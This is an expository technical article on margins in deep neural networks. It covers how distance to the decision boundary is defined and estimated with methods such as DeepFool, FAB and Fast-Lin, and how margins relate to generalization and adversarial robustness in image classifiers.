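# Margins of deep networks: distance to the decision boundary, generalization and robustness

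## What a margin is, and why it was expected to matter

A margin measures how far an example lies from the point at which a classifier would change its answer. The concept comes from linear classifiers, which separate two classes of data with a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions. Many such planes may separate the same data, but the one farthest from the data on both sides tends to classify new examples well, and small errors in an input do not change its answer. Deep neural networks separate classes with curved surfaces in spaces of thousands of dimensions, and it is not obvious how much of the reasoning about linear classifiers applies to them.

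### Classifiers, accuracy and distance

A classifier assigns an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, to one of k classes. A neural network does this by computing one score per class, f₁(x) to f_k(x), called logits. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, but the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, so an arbitrarily small step can change the prediction. Many papers, including *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018), define a separate boundary for each pair of classes i and j, as the set where f_i(x) = f_j(x). This set also includes inputs for which a third class scores higher than both, and crossing the boundary there doesn't change the prediction.

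Training accuracy is the share of training examples that a network classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share on examples it has not seen. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and it can vary greatly between networks with similar training accuracy. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) compares three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. All three reached nearly 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%, so the gaps were roughly 45, 29 and 15 percentage points. The network with the lowest test accuracy was trained on data in which 20% of the labels were corrupted. Distinguishing these networks requires a measure other than training accuracy, and distance to the decision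 boundary is one candidate.

Measuring distance requires a norm, which is a rule for assigning a length to a change δ in the input. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change in any coordinate. The two can differ greatly for the same change. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image changes by 0.1, the maximum norm is 0.1 and the Euclidean norm is 2.8. Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

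An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the predicted class. "Small" has no fixed threshold, but it usually means that a person would give the altered image the same label, and often that they would notice no difference. Random changes of the same size usually don't change the predicted class.

### Three margins

Let y be the true class of an example x. The **output margin** is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit:

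m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than y.

This margin is positive when the network classifies x correctly and negative when it does not. A single evaluation of the network gives the margin's exact value. It is also called the "class margin" or "logit margin", and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses both terms.

The **input margin** is the distance from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary:

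d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ lies on the decision boundary.

The input margin is measured in the units of the input, such as pixel intensity, whereas the output margin is measured in logits. Computing the input margin exactly is intractable for a deep network, so researchers use estimates such as the linearized margin, which is computed from the network's first-order approximation at the input x.

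The **hidden margin** applies the same definition at a hidden layer. Jiang and colleagues treat the layers up to that point as a feature extractor, which turns x into a list of activations h, and the remaining layers as a classifier that takes h as its input. The hidden margin is the smallest change to h that reaches this classifier's decision boundary. At layer zero, where h is the input itself, it equals the input margin.

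Mouton (2024) warns in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that authors use the word "margin" interchangeably for all three quantities. In an older usage, a classifier has a single margin for its whole training set, which is the distance from the closest training example to the decision boundary. In work on deep networks, each example usually has its own margin, and the margin distribution is the collection of these values over the training set.

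### The linear case

A two-class example with two input coordinates shows how the quantities come apart. Let

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

be the logit of the first class minus the logit of the second, so that the decision boundary is the line f(x) = 0. At the point (3, 4), which belongs to the first class, the output margin is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. To find the input margin, note that the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5. A step of length one directly against this vector lowers f by 5, and no other direction lowers it faster. The boundary is therefore 20/5 = 4 away, at the point (0.6, 0.8), where 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. In general, the distance from x to the boundary of a linear classifier with weights w and offset b is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

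The distance depends on the norm. Under the maximum norm, moving both coordinates by t counts as a distance of t, the same as moving only one. Doing so lowers f by 7t, so the distance to the boundary is 20/7, or about 2.9.

Multiplying both weights and the offset by ten raises the output at (3, 4) to 200 and the length of the weight vector to 50, so the distance is still 4 and the line has not moved. The network's apparent confidence, however, increases. With two classes, an output margin of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for the predicted class, and an output margin of 10 to more than 0.9999. A network can therefore become far more confident about every training example without any of them lying farther from the boundary.

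Hidden margins also depend on how the layers are scaled, even when the network's function stays the same. Suppose a first layer multiplies the input by ten, h = 10x, and a second layer computes 0.3h₁ + 0.4h₂ − 5. The network still computes the original function, with output margin 20 and input margin 4. But the activations at our point are now (30, 40), the second layer's weight vector has length 0.5, and the hidden margin is 20/0.5 = 40. Comparing hidden margins between layers or networks therefore requires some form of normalization.

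Output and input margin are still connected through the steepness of the function. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives the general rule that no perturbation shorter than m(x)/L can change the prediction. Here L is the Lipschitz constant, the most the output margin can change per unit of distance in the input. In the linear example, L is 5 everywhere and the rule gives exactly 4. A deep network is steep in some places and flat in others, and L reflects the steepest place, so m(x)/L is only a lower limit on the input margin, which may be much larger.

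The support vector machine turns the linear calculation into a training method. Cortes and Vapnik (1995) developed it in *Support-Vector Networks* from earlier work by Vapnik. It looks for the separating plane with the largest distance to the closest training examples. The weights can take any scale without moving the plane, so the method fixes the scale by requiring an output of at least 1 for every training example of one class and at most −1 for every example of the other, with equality for the closest ones. These closest examples, called support vectors, lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the plane, so maximizing the distance is the same as minimizing the weight norm. If (3, 4) were the closest training example in the case above, fixing the scale would mean dividing everything by 20. The weights would become (0.15, 0.2), with length 0.25, and the distance would still be 1/0.25 = 4.

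### Two inherited expectations

Deep learning took over two expectations from this body of work. They often appear together, but they rest on different grounds.

The expectation about generalization runs as follows:

- If two classifiers fit the training data equally well, theory gives the stronger guarantee on test error to the one from the more restricted family.
- Demanding a large margin restricts the family.
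- Therefore a classifier with a larger margin should generalize better.

For linear classifiers, theory supports both premises. Cortes and Vapnik measure the richness of a family by its VC dimension, roughly the largest number of points that members of the family can label in every possible way. For unconstrained linear classifiers, it grows with the number of input dimensions, but limiting the weight norm can push it below that number. They also show that, for data that a plane can separate, the expected error on a test example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The dimension of the space does not appear in this bound.

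Their experiments fit the theory well. On 7,300 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, they mapped each image into a space of polynomial features and separated the classes there. Going from polynomials of degree two to degree seven raised the number of dimensions from about 33,000 to about 10¹⁶, yet the test error fell from 4.7% to 4.3%. One would ordinarily expect severe overfitting with so many dimensions and so few examples. However, the method maximizes distance in the feature space, which in the terms used above is closer to a hidden margin than to an input margin. The features were also fixed in advance, whereas a deep network learns its own.

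The argument does not automatically transfer to deep networks. A flexible boundary can bend away from each training example and still run anywhere in between, so the second premise needs a new justification. Even in the linear case, the premises do not fully establish the conclusion, because a bound limits how large the test error can be but does not determine which of two classifiers has the lower error. In 2024 Mouton judged that deep networks still lacked the theoretical foundation that support vector machines have. Theoretical work has continued since, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives bounds from the average distance to the boundary over the data distribution.

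The expectation about robustness is much simpler:

- The input margin at x is the length of the shortest change that brings x to the decision boundary.
- A given perturbation is shorter than that.
- Therefore the perturbation does not change the predicted class.

This is true by definition, for linear classifiers and deep networks alike. But the guarantee covers only the example at which the margin was measured and the norm used to measure it. The large input margins that Elsayed and colleagues set out to obtain on the training set protect the training examples, but test examples are equally far from the boundary only if the margins generalize. A large output margin guarantees nothing without a limit on L.

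### Accurate networks, small perturbations

Together, these two expectations suggest that a network with high test accuracy should also resist small perturbations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) state this expectation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, on the grounds that a small perturbation cannot change what an image shows. They then searched for the smallest perturbations that would change a network's prediction, and found them for every example they tried. They named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They got AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs as an ostrich using changes that are hard to see.

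In their experiments on handwritten digits, a small network with two hidden layers made no errors on the training set and 1.64% on the test set. The average perturbation needed to make it misclassify an image had a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, or a Euclidean length of about 1.6 over 784 pixels. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a length of about 2.8, yet it caused no errors, and noise three times stronger caused only 5%. The same experiments give a first hint that higher accuracy does not always come with a larger distance to the decision boundary. The largest average perturbation, 0.14 per pixel, was for a heavily constrained linear classifier with a test error of 20%. Linear models are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

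The effect persists after more than a decade of progress in accuracy. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, after standard training on CIFAR-10. Using perturbations computed for 100 test images, they report that accuracy falls from 95.25% to 51.43% at a Euclidean length of 0.1, to 1.91% at 0.25 and to zero at 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 0.25 spread evenly over them changes each value by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

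Part of the reason may be the number of dimensions. For a linear function with random weights w, the output at a d-dimensional input x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the distance to the decision boundary, about ‖x‖/√d. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a distance of this order also suffices to reach the boundary in convolutional networks with random weights, under certain conditions on their architecture. These networks are untrained, though, and one might have hoped that training would move the boundary farther away.

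Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss, can make the network more robust but tends to lower its accuracy on unperturbed images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues had 79.93% accuracy under perturbations of length 0.25, but its accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 90.83%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 20 CIFAR-10 models built to withstand Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5 with standard models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images.

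A network can have both high test accuracy and small margins, because accuracy measures only which side of the boundary an example falls on, not how far away the boundary is. But a new photograph normally differs from every training photograph by far more than 0.25. The standard network still classifies about 95 in 100 new photographs correctly, even though a step of 0.25 in the right direction would move nearly all of these across the boundary.

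## Measuring the distance to the boundary

To find the input margin of an example, one has to find the shortest perturbation that makes two logits equal. Elsayed and colleagues write this as an optimization problem for the predicted class i and one other class j:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f_i(x + δ) = f_j(x + δ).

With k classes there are k − 1 such problems, and the smallest of their solutions is the input margin. Taking the smallest also rules out points where i and j tie but a third class scores higher than both. The third class must tie with i somewhere between x and such a point, so its boundary with i is closer to x. For images, x + δ must usually also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

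For a linear classifier, a formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary. In a deep network, the boundary is a curved surface of points where logits tie, and no formula gives the nearest one. A search can end at a point that is closer to the input than the boundary points around it, even though another part of the boundary is closer.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The exact distance to the boundary is hard to compute for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we know which neurons are on, the network is linear and the distance is easy to compute, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Exact solvers represent each neuron's state as a binary variable and rule out as many patterns as they can. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation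 of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, cite a case in which one such solver, Reluplex, took a few hours for a single example on a network with five inputs and 300 neurons.

Computing the exact distance to the boundary is NP-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Weng and colleagues prove that even approximating the distance is hard when perturbations are measured by the sum of the absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance for networks with n neurons (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons). The theorem concerns the worst network of a given size, and trained networks may be easier. Still, Paiton and colleagues in 2026 describe an exact solution as infeasible for deep networks.

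Researchers can bound the distance from above and below. The distance from x to any input that the network assigns to another class is an upper bound, because the straight line between them must cross the boundary. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation shorter than a certain length changes the prediction.

### The linearized margin

The cheapest estimate replaces the network with its first-order approximation at x and solves the linear problem instead. Write g(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) for the lead of the predicted class over class j. The derivation has four steps:

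1. Close to x, g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ. The gradient ∇g(x) lists the slope of g along each input coordinate.
2. The approximation reaches zero when ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x), so the perturbation has to lower g by exactly g(x).
3. The most that a perturbation of length 1 can lower the approximation is, by definition, the dual norm of the gradient, ‖∇g(x)‖\*. A perturbation of length r can lower it by at most r‖∇g(x)‖\*.
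4. The shortest sufficient perturbation therefore has length g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖\*.

In terms of the logits, the linearized margin between classes i and j is

|f_i(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖\*.

The dual norm depends on how one measures the perturbation. Take the linear example from before, with slopes 3 and 4 and an output margin of 20:

- **Euclidean norm (l2).** The dual norm is again the Euclidean norm, here 5, which gives the familiar distance of 4.
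- **Maximum norm (l∞).** The dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, here 7, which again gives 20/7.
- **Sum of absolute changes (l1).** Moving one coordinate uses up what another could have had, so the best perturbation moves only the steepest one. The dual norm is the largest absolute slope, here 4, and the distance is 20/4 = 5.

The estimate requires one forward pass to compute the logits and one backward pass per class to compute a gradient. The formula also works at a hidden layer, with gradients taken with respect to the activations, but the results must then be normalized before comparing networks.

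Like the true distance, the estimate does not depend on the scale of the logits. But using probabilities instead of logits can make it far too large. With two classes, the difference between the two probabilities is tanh(g/2), which is almost flat when g is large. Linearizing that function gives an estimate of sinh(g)/‖∇g‖\* instead of g/‖∇g‖\*. In the linear example, the estimate would be about 49 million rather than 4, even though the boundary is in the same place.

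### What a linear approximation misses

A function of one variable shows how the estimate fails. Let the logit difference be g(x) = 1 − x², so the boundary is at x = 1 and x = −1. At x = 0.5, g is 0.75 and the slope is −1, so the linearized margin is 0.75, but the true distance is 0.5. At x = 0.1, g is 0.99 and the slope is only −0.2, so the linearized margin is 4.95, but the true distance is 0.9.

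The true distance is g(x) divided by the average steepness between x and the boundary, whereas the linearized margin is g(x) divided by the steepness at x. Between x = 0.1 and the boundary at x = 1, the average steepness is 1.1, which is 5.5 times the steepness at 0.1, so the estimate is 5.5 times too large. The estimate is too small when the function is steeper at x than it is on average on the way to the boundary. For g(x) = (1 − x)³ at x = 0, the estimate is 1/3 and the true distance is 1. The linearized margin is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance.

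One remedy is to repeat the calculation, which is Newton's method for finding the zero of a function. From 0.5, a step of 0.75 leads to x = 1.25, on the far side of the boundary. There g is −0.5625 and the slope is −2.5, so the second step goes back by 0.225, to 1.025. A third step leads to 1.0003. The error in the distance is 0.25 after the first step and 0.0003 after the third.

### DeepFool and its successors

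*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this idea iteratively. At each step it computes the linearized margin to every other class from the current point and moves to the nearest of these approximate boundaries, stopping when the predicted class changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the result crosses the boundary. Because the network assigns the final input to another class, that input's distance from x is an upper bound on the input margin.

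The bound can be loose, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that they have no guarantee of finding the shortest perturbation. In the example above, DeepFool would stop at 1.25, where the class has already changed, without taking the steps back. In more than one dimension, the path can also drift sideways and add to the error, because each step heads for the boundary nearest to the current point, which need not be the boundary nearest to x.

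DeepFool was attractive because it was fast. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop and found perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's norm. The earlier optimization method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds and averaged 2.4%. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, took 0.18 seconds but needed perturbations of about 12%. DeepFool can fail to change the class. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) handled these failures by adding random noise to the image and trying again until the attack succeeded.

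The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, addresses both sources of looseness. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linearization and change what happens around it:

- At each step the algorithm finds the point on the approximate boundary nearest to the current position, and also the one nearest to the original example. It moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the path from drifting.
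- Whenever the class has changed, the algorithm moves 10% of the way back towards the original example and continues from there, so that it can find shorter perturbations.
- At the end, a short search along the line between the best result and the original example trims the remaining excess.
- The whole procedure can start again from random points near the example, and the shortest perturbation counts.

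Croce and Hein compared attacks on six networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, each at five Euclidean perturbation sizes. They report robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after an attack limited to a given size, so a lower figure means that the attack found shorter perturbations. The average was 56.1% for DeepFool and 35.6% for FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool's figure was 91 percentage points above that of the best attack, so DeepFool alone would have made a fragile network look robust. FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per step. With 100 restarts it took about 12 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but ten restarts took 1.2 seconds and gave nearly the same average robust accuracy, 36.4%.

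An upper bound can also be loose because the attack gets no usable gradient. Projected gradient descent, a common attack, raises the network's loss step by step while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size. Against one CIFAR-10 network, it left robust accuracy at 90.2% for changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Croce and Hein then divided all the logits by a million, which leaves the predictions and the boundary unchanged. The same attack now reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with larger steps. The original logits were so large that the gradient of the loss had been vanishing. FAB avoids this problem by using differences between logits, and it reduced robust accuracy to 0.3% on the unmodified network.

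No attack finds the shortest perturbation every time. On a subset of ImageNet, projected gradient descent did slightly better than FAB in the Euclidean norm. The most recent work therefore combines attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run several attacks that each minimize the length of the perturbation, and keep the shortest result for each image. One of these attacks uses a linearized margin to set its starting distance from the example. They divide a fixed budget of forward and backward passes among the attacks greedily, at each step adding the attack that brings the largest improvement per pass.

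Scionis and colleagues tested the combination on 13 robust networks that they had not used to choose it, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. In the Euclidean norm, it matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of the 13 networks even with the smallest budget. With the largest budget, it reached between 98.4% and almost 100% of the best result from the entire pool of attacks. That result is still an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because an attack outside the pool might find a shorter perturbation.

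Thousands of passes per image are practical for a benchmark, but not for every study. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes the choice of attack as a compromise between effectiveness, running time and the range of distances over which the attack works. Its experiments use the fast gradient sign method, one of the fastest and least precise options.

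### Searching for the tie directly

Attacks look for a misclassified input, but one can also use a general-purpose optimizer to look for a nearby point on the boundary. The optimizer minimizes the distance to x, subject to the two class scores being equal and no other score being higher. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, did this for a 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network's inputs were 200 numbers summarizing each image rather than its pixels, which made the search easier. The point found is on the boundary but is not necessarily the nearest one, so its distance from x is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. To check for closer points, they ran several optimization packages from the same starting points. The packages almost always agreed, and some of the algorithms found a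 closer point for fewer than 5% of the images.

Two of their images illustrate the advantage over attacks of a fixed size. For one, maximizing the error within a distance of 0.5 produced an adversarial image at a distance of 0.494, although the boundary was only 0.178 away. The other was 2.14 from the boundary, so an attack limited to 0.5 could not have found an adversarial image.

The computing time depends heavily on the size of the problem. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) reports under a second per example for small models on a 2017 laptop. Paiton and colleagues applied an optimizer of this type to full CIFAR-10 images, but to only 100 of them. Mouton ruled out the approach for a study of 550 networks because it would have taken too much computing time.

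A much simpler method searches along a fixed direction by repeated halving. It starts with two points on the line, one classified as the original class and one as another class, then tests their midpoint and keeps the half whose endpoints have different classes. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the starting interval. The method needs only forward passes, not gradients, and again gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

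The bound is very loose for random directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows why in the case of a flat boundary at distance R. Along a direction at an angle θ to the shortest path, the boundary is R/cos θ away. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path, and the magnitude of cos θ is typically about 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the boundary along such a direction would be around 55 times as far away as its nearest point, and half of all directions lead away from the boundary. This fits the earlier observation that networks tolerate random noise far larger than the adversarial perturbations that fool them.

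A line between two images that the network assigns to different classes must cross the boundary, but this crossing, too, is usually far from the nearest boundary point. Repeatedly halving the line also finds only one crossing, and there may be several. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that most lines cross the boundary once, and that multiple crossings are more common between test images than between training images. Lines between images are more useful for studying the shape of a class region than for measuring margins. For example, 89% of the lines between correctly classified ships in the test set stayed entirely within the ship class.

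The gradient gives a far better direction. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along it for the actual boundary crossing instead of relying on the linear estimate of its location. The crossing they found was on average 1.06 times as far from the image as the nearest known boundary point. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the set of valid images before it reached the boundary.

### Lower bounds

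These searches cannot prove that no shorter perturbation exists, but verification methods can prove that no perturbation below a certain length changes the prediction. The simplest method uses the rule from the previous section, which gives m(x)/L as that length. One can bound the Lipschitz constant L by multiplying the largest stretching factors of all the layers, which amounts to assuming that the worst case occurs in every layer at once. Weng and colleagues found that for deep networks this makes the lower bound on the distance close to zero.

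The Fast-Lin method considers only inputs within a distance ε of x and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can receive. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is always on or always off, so it behaves linearly. Otherwise, Fast-Lin encloses the neuron's output between two parallel lines. For example, if a neuron's input y lies between −1 and 3, its output is the larger of y and zero, and the lines that enclose it are 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1).

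Replacing every neuron in this way gives a lower bound, linear in the input, on the predicted class's lead over each other class. The minimum of this bound over the ball is its value at x minus ε times the dual norm of its slopes. If the minimum is positive for every other class, no perturbation of length ε or less changes the prediction. The algorithm tries different values of ε and returns the largest for which all these minimums are positive.

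In 2018 Weng and colleagues reported that, on networks small enough for Reluplex to compute the exact distance, their lower bounds were a third to a half of that distance and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. For networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons, the computation took tens of seconds on a single processor core. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) extends such bounds to networks with activation functions other than ReLU. The bounds are loose because they replace each activation function with straight lines that enclose it, and the resulting error accumulates with every layer and grows with the range of inputs each neuron can receive.

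CLEVER, an estimate of a lower bound on the distance, scales to large networks but carries no guarantee. It estimates the network's maximum steepness near x from its steepness at sampled points, and uses that estimate in place of L. If the sample misses the steepest spot, the result can exceed the true distance.

### How accurate is the linearized margin?

Studies of generalization need margins for thousands of examples in hundreds of networks, and most have used the linearized margin because other methods took too much computation. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared it with the distances to the boundary points their optimizers had found. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the linearized margin was too small by a factor of about two. For images farther away, the factor reached 20 or more.

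Mouton's 2024 dissertation reports a different result. It compares a constrained optimizer with a modified DeepFool that takes only a quarter of each step, keeps the image within its valid range, and steps back after crossing the boundary instead of stopping there. With full steps, this method produces the sequence 1.25, 1.025, 1.0003 from the example above. The quarter-step version found closer boundary points than the optimizer did, and the two highest logits at those points differed by at most 0.0001.

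The comparison covered 500 training images in each of 20 convolutional networks, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and ten on CINIC-10, a similar but larger collection. The mean linearized margin was too large in all ten CIFAR-10 networks and nearly right in the CINIC-10 networks, where there were small errors in both directions. At the first hidden layer, the linearized margin could be far too large or far too small for the CIFAR-10 networks, and was slightly too small for the CINIC-10 networks. Mouton also compared individual images in one network from each group and found that the two measurements agreed when the margin was very small and diverged as it grew.

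Both studies therefore find that linearization works best close to the boundary, but they disagree about the direction of the error. The slope argument suggests that both can be right. Mouton's CIFAR-10 networks must be flatter at the training images than on the way to the boundary, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network must be steeper there. The networks differed in architecture and input format, and it is not known which difference matters, so a correction factor taken from one family of networks can't be assumed to hold for another.

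### When a cruder estimate ranks networks better

Only the order of the networks' margins matters for predicting which networks have higher test accuracy. Mouton tested whether better margin measurements improve this prediction, using the 550 networks from a public competition on predicting generalization. The networks fall into eight groups, and within each group Mouton ranked them by their mean margin over up to 5,000 training images. The table gives the rank correlation with test accuracy, averaged over the groups. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

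| Estimate | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Modified DeepFool, full steps | 0.256 | 0.530 |
| Modified DeepFool, quarter steps | 0.188 | 0.525 |

The quarter steps find the closest boundary points, but the input margins they give rank the networks least accurately. The differences are small and depend on how one scores the ranking. On a measure designed to filter out coincidental correlations, the quarter steps come first for input margins and last for hidden margins. The DeepFool calculations took about 14 days on one graphics processor, mostly for the hidden margins, and gave no consistent improvement. Mouton concludes that imprecise measurement is not the main reason why margins fail to predict generalization.

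Part of the explanation is that many errors in the linearized margin do not make its predictions worse. If it were twice too large in every network, the ranking would be unaffected. Errors that differ between networks can change the ranking, but not necessarily for the worse. Suppose one network has a true margin of 0.5 and a linearized margin of 0.75, as in the example with 1 − x², and another is linear with a margin of 0.6. The linearized margin ranks the first network higher, although its true margin is smaller. If the first network also has the higher test accuracy, the linearized margin predicts the order correctly and the true margin does not. This could happen by chance. It could also happen systematically, because the linearized margin depends on how steep the network is at the training examples, and that steepness may carry information about generalization that the distance to the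 boundary does not. Mouton's results do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

Measuring a margin more accurately can help only to the extent that the margin is related to test accuracy. The result for Mouton's constrained margins, which allow the input to move only along the directions in which the data vary most, is consistent with this. Replacing linearization with the modified DeepFool raised their average rank correlation from 0.58 to 0.66.

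## Margins at hidden layers

In Mouton's comparison, the margin at the first hidden layer ranked networks by test accuracy much better than the margin at the input. But hidden margins are harder to interpret, because their size depends on how the layers are scaled and because the nearest boundary point in a hidden layer may not correspond to any image.

### Splitting a network in two

One can split a feedforward network after any layer into a feature map φ, which computes the activations h = φ(x) at that layer, and a classifier, which takes h as input.

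The linearized hidden margin is the score of the true class y minus the highest score of any other class j, divided by the length of that difference's gradient with respect to the hidden activations h instead of the input x. Jiang and colleagues leave out misclassified examples, whose margins are negative, partly so that they can take logarithms.

At the last hidden layer, the remaining classifier is linear. The logit of class j is w_j·h + b_j, so the gradient of the difference between the logits of classes y and j has length ‖w_y − w_j‖ for every h, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary with class j. At earlier layers the formula is an approximation, with the errors described above for the input.

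### The rescaling problem

The rescaling in the earlier linear example also works in ReLU networks, because multiplying a ReLU's input by ten multiplies its output by ten. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every logit, prediction and input margin unchanged.

The hidden margin between the two layers, however, becomes ten times larger. In the formula, the difference between the logits is unchanged, but the gradient is a tenth of what it was, because a step of a given length in the enlarged space now has a tenth of the effect. A hidden margin of 2 becomes 20. (In a network with biases, one also has to multiply the first layer's biases by ten.)

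Jiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the spread of the activations. They compute the variance of each activation over the training examples, add up these variances and take the square root:

normalized margin = hidden margin / √ν, where ν = Var(h₁) + Var(h₂) + … + Var(h_n).

They call ν the "total variation", and Mouton calls it the total variance. Suppose a layer has two activations with variances 9 and 16. Then √ν = √(9 + 16) = 5, and a margin of 2 becomes a normalized margin of 0.4. Multiplying the activations by ten raises the variances to 900 and 1,600 and the margin to 20. √ν is then 50, so the normalized margin is still 0.4.

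The quantity √ν is also the root-mean-square distance of the activations from their average, so a normalized margin of 0.4 means the boundary is 40% of that distance away. Normalizing also helps when layers differ in width, which Mouton names as a second obstacle to comparing hidden margins. If we duplicate every neuron in a layer and halve the outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but the hidden margin and √ν both grow by a factor of √2, so the normalized margin doesn't change.

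But the normalization cancels only a rescaling of the whole layer, and single neurons in a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. Suppose the later layers compute 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 5 and both activations have variance 1. At an output margin of 20, the hidden margin is 4 and the normalized margin is 4/√2, or about 2.8. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten raises the hidden margin to about 5 but raises √ν to about 10, so the normalized margin falls to about 0.5.

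In 2018 Jiang and colleagues tested the normalization by predicting the generalization gap with and without it for three collections of networks. Leaving it out lowered the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in the gap explained by the prediction, from 0.94 to 0.89, from 0.87 to 0.82 and from 0.97 to 0.95. These small drops suggest that ordinary training rarely produces the extreme rescalings that are theoretically possible.

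### Spread within classes

The total variance ignores the labels. It counts the distance between classes, which makes them easier to separate, in the same way as the scatter within a class. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, replace it with the k-variance, which they compute separately for each class:

1. Draw two random samples of k examples from the class.
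2. Pair each example in one sample with an example in the other, so that the average distance between the activations of paired examples is as small as possible.
3. The k-variance is the expected value of this average over repeated draws.

They then average the k-variance over the classes and divide the linearized hidden margin by this average. Since the k-variance is a distance between activations, scaling a layer by ten also multiplies the k-variance by ten, and the factor cancels as before. Their experiments use about 100 examples per sample for most datasets.

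A class with two tight clusters shows how k-variance differs from ordinary variance. Suppose half of the activations are at one point and half at another, 10 units away. The standard deviation is 5. With k = 1, the two examples drawn come from different clusters half the time, so the k-variance is also 5. With k = 100, each sample contains about 50 examples from each cluster. Nearly all of them can be paired within their own cluster, and the k-variance falls to about 0.56. If the activations are scattered through a space with many dimensions, most examples are far from any possible partner, even in large samples. Chuang and colleagues prove that the k-variance falls at least as fast as 1/√k for tightly clustered classes, but for a general distribution in d dimensions they guarantee only a rate of k^(−1/d).

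Their divisor comes from a bound on the test error that is lower when margins are large, the k-variance within each class is small, and the later layers have a small Lipschitz constant. They therefore divide output margins by the k-variance times an estimate of that constant. For the linearized hidden margin, they set the constant to 1, because in a ReLU network the gradient of this margin has length almost exactly 1 wherever it exists. But the linearized margin can jump where a neuron switches on or off, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. The number they compute therefore has the same form as the bound but isn't guaranteed to limit the test error.

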